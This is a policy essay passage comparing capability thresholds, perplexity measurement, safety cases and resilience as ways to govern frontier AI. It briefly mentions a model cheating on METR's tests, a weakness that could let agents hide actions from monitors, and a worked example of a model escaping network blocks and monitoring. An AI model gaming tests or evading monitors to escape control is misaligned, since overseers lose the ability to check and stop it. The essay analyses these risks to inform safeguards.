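Amodei would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He gives no figures for these levels, which a qualified government agency would set, but he prefers them to limits on computing power. Companies would have to comply, as in aviation or medicine, because one careless company could endanger everyone.

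In an essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible first limit because a developer who can't follow a model's behaviour can't check the other safeguards either. The essay leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

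OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Using perplexity avoids the problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model isn't carrying out a task and has no tests to cheat on.

The measure has other weaknesses. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of one in sixteen. If one handles the word whole, its perplexity is 16, but if the other splits it into two pieces and gives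 each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Researchers can correct for this by agreeing on a common unit and text, but a developer could still train its model on that text.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its score stayed the same. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

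Shared thresholds need measurements that outsiders can repeat, an agency that can stop a company from proceeding, and enough time between the threshold and the danger. They also need to cover every developer near the frontier. Otherwise, the most capable developer left out gets the advantage that Anthropic was worried about in February.

### The case for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using it to help decide whether to develop or release a model.

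A threshold usually lets the developer continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough before going on. Safety cases suit a hazard that nobody fully understands, because a good reviewer can refuse one if the developer hasn't dealt with an obvious possibility. A test for cyberattacks won't reveal a danger that its designers never thought of.

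Suppose a developer wants to show that a model in training can't do serious damage on the internet. The developer might argue that the network blocks the model from getting out, and that monitors would catch any attempt in time for staff to stop it. If the block fails 1% of the time and the monitors miss 5% of attempts, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05% only if the failures are independent. But the weakness METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide their actions from the monitors, and a model able to escape might well be able to use it. A reviewer would therefore have to ask for evidence about both failures happening together.

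OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration because they will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, the company required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

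As a result of this work, the company now has a practical rule of training frontier models without live internet access. An engineer can check this directly, so it is closer to a repair than most of what AI policies contain.

But a company can treat a safety case as one more form to fill in. The people who write it want the project to continue and know far more about it than any outside reader. Safety cases work only if someone independent can reject them, test their claims and demand a new version when the model or its surroundings change. OpenAI's safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review its decisions, which is better than leaving them to the training team but is not independent verification.

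### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that controlling the most capable models is the right priority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI will probably spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Because people disagree so much about the risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help under many assumptions. They call this resilience, and it includes protecting computer systems from attack, reporting incidents, and giving defenders access to good AI tools.

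Their argument fits a hazard with no known date fairly well, because nobody has to predict when a model will become dangerous or agree on how to measure the danger. A hospital that can restore its records quickly is safer from criminals, whether or not they use AI. Much of the work is also ordinary repair, which regulators already know how to order and inspect.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that safeguards inside a model can be easy to get round, since a request often doesn't reveal how the answer will be used. The same persuasive email may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and a filter at the recipient's end has more information to distinguish the two. Attackers may also use models with few safeguards, and a halt at one company doesn't affect those models.

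Resilience requires defenders to repair faults faster than AI helps attackers find them, which looks difficult. Organisations fixed a smaller share of known, exploited software flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and CISA has already had to shorten some of its deadlines to three days. During its September pause, OpenAI also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no new version at the time, so users remained exposed for months.

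Resilience also works only if harm arrives in amounts that society can survive and learn from. A bank can recover from a fraud and improve its checks. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, as Lifland and Häggström fear, there might be no recovery, and good backups would be little help. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends heavily on how likely such an escape is and how much warning would come before it. If AI advances slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, defenders would have years to respond to smaller failures, but a sudden jump from AI systems improving themselves might leave them with weeks.
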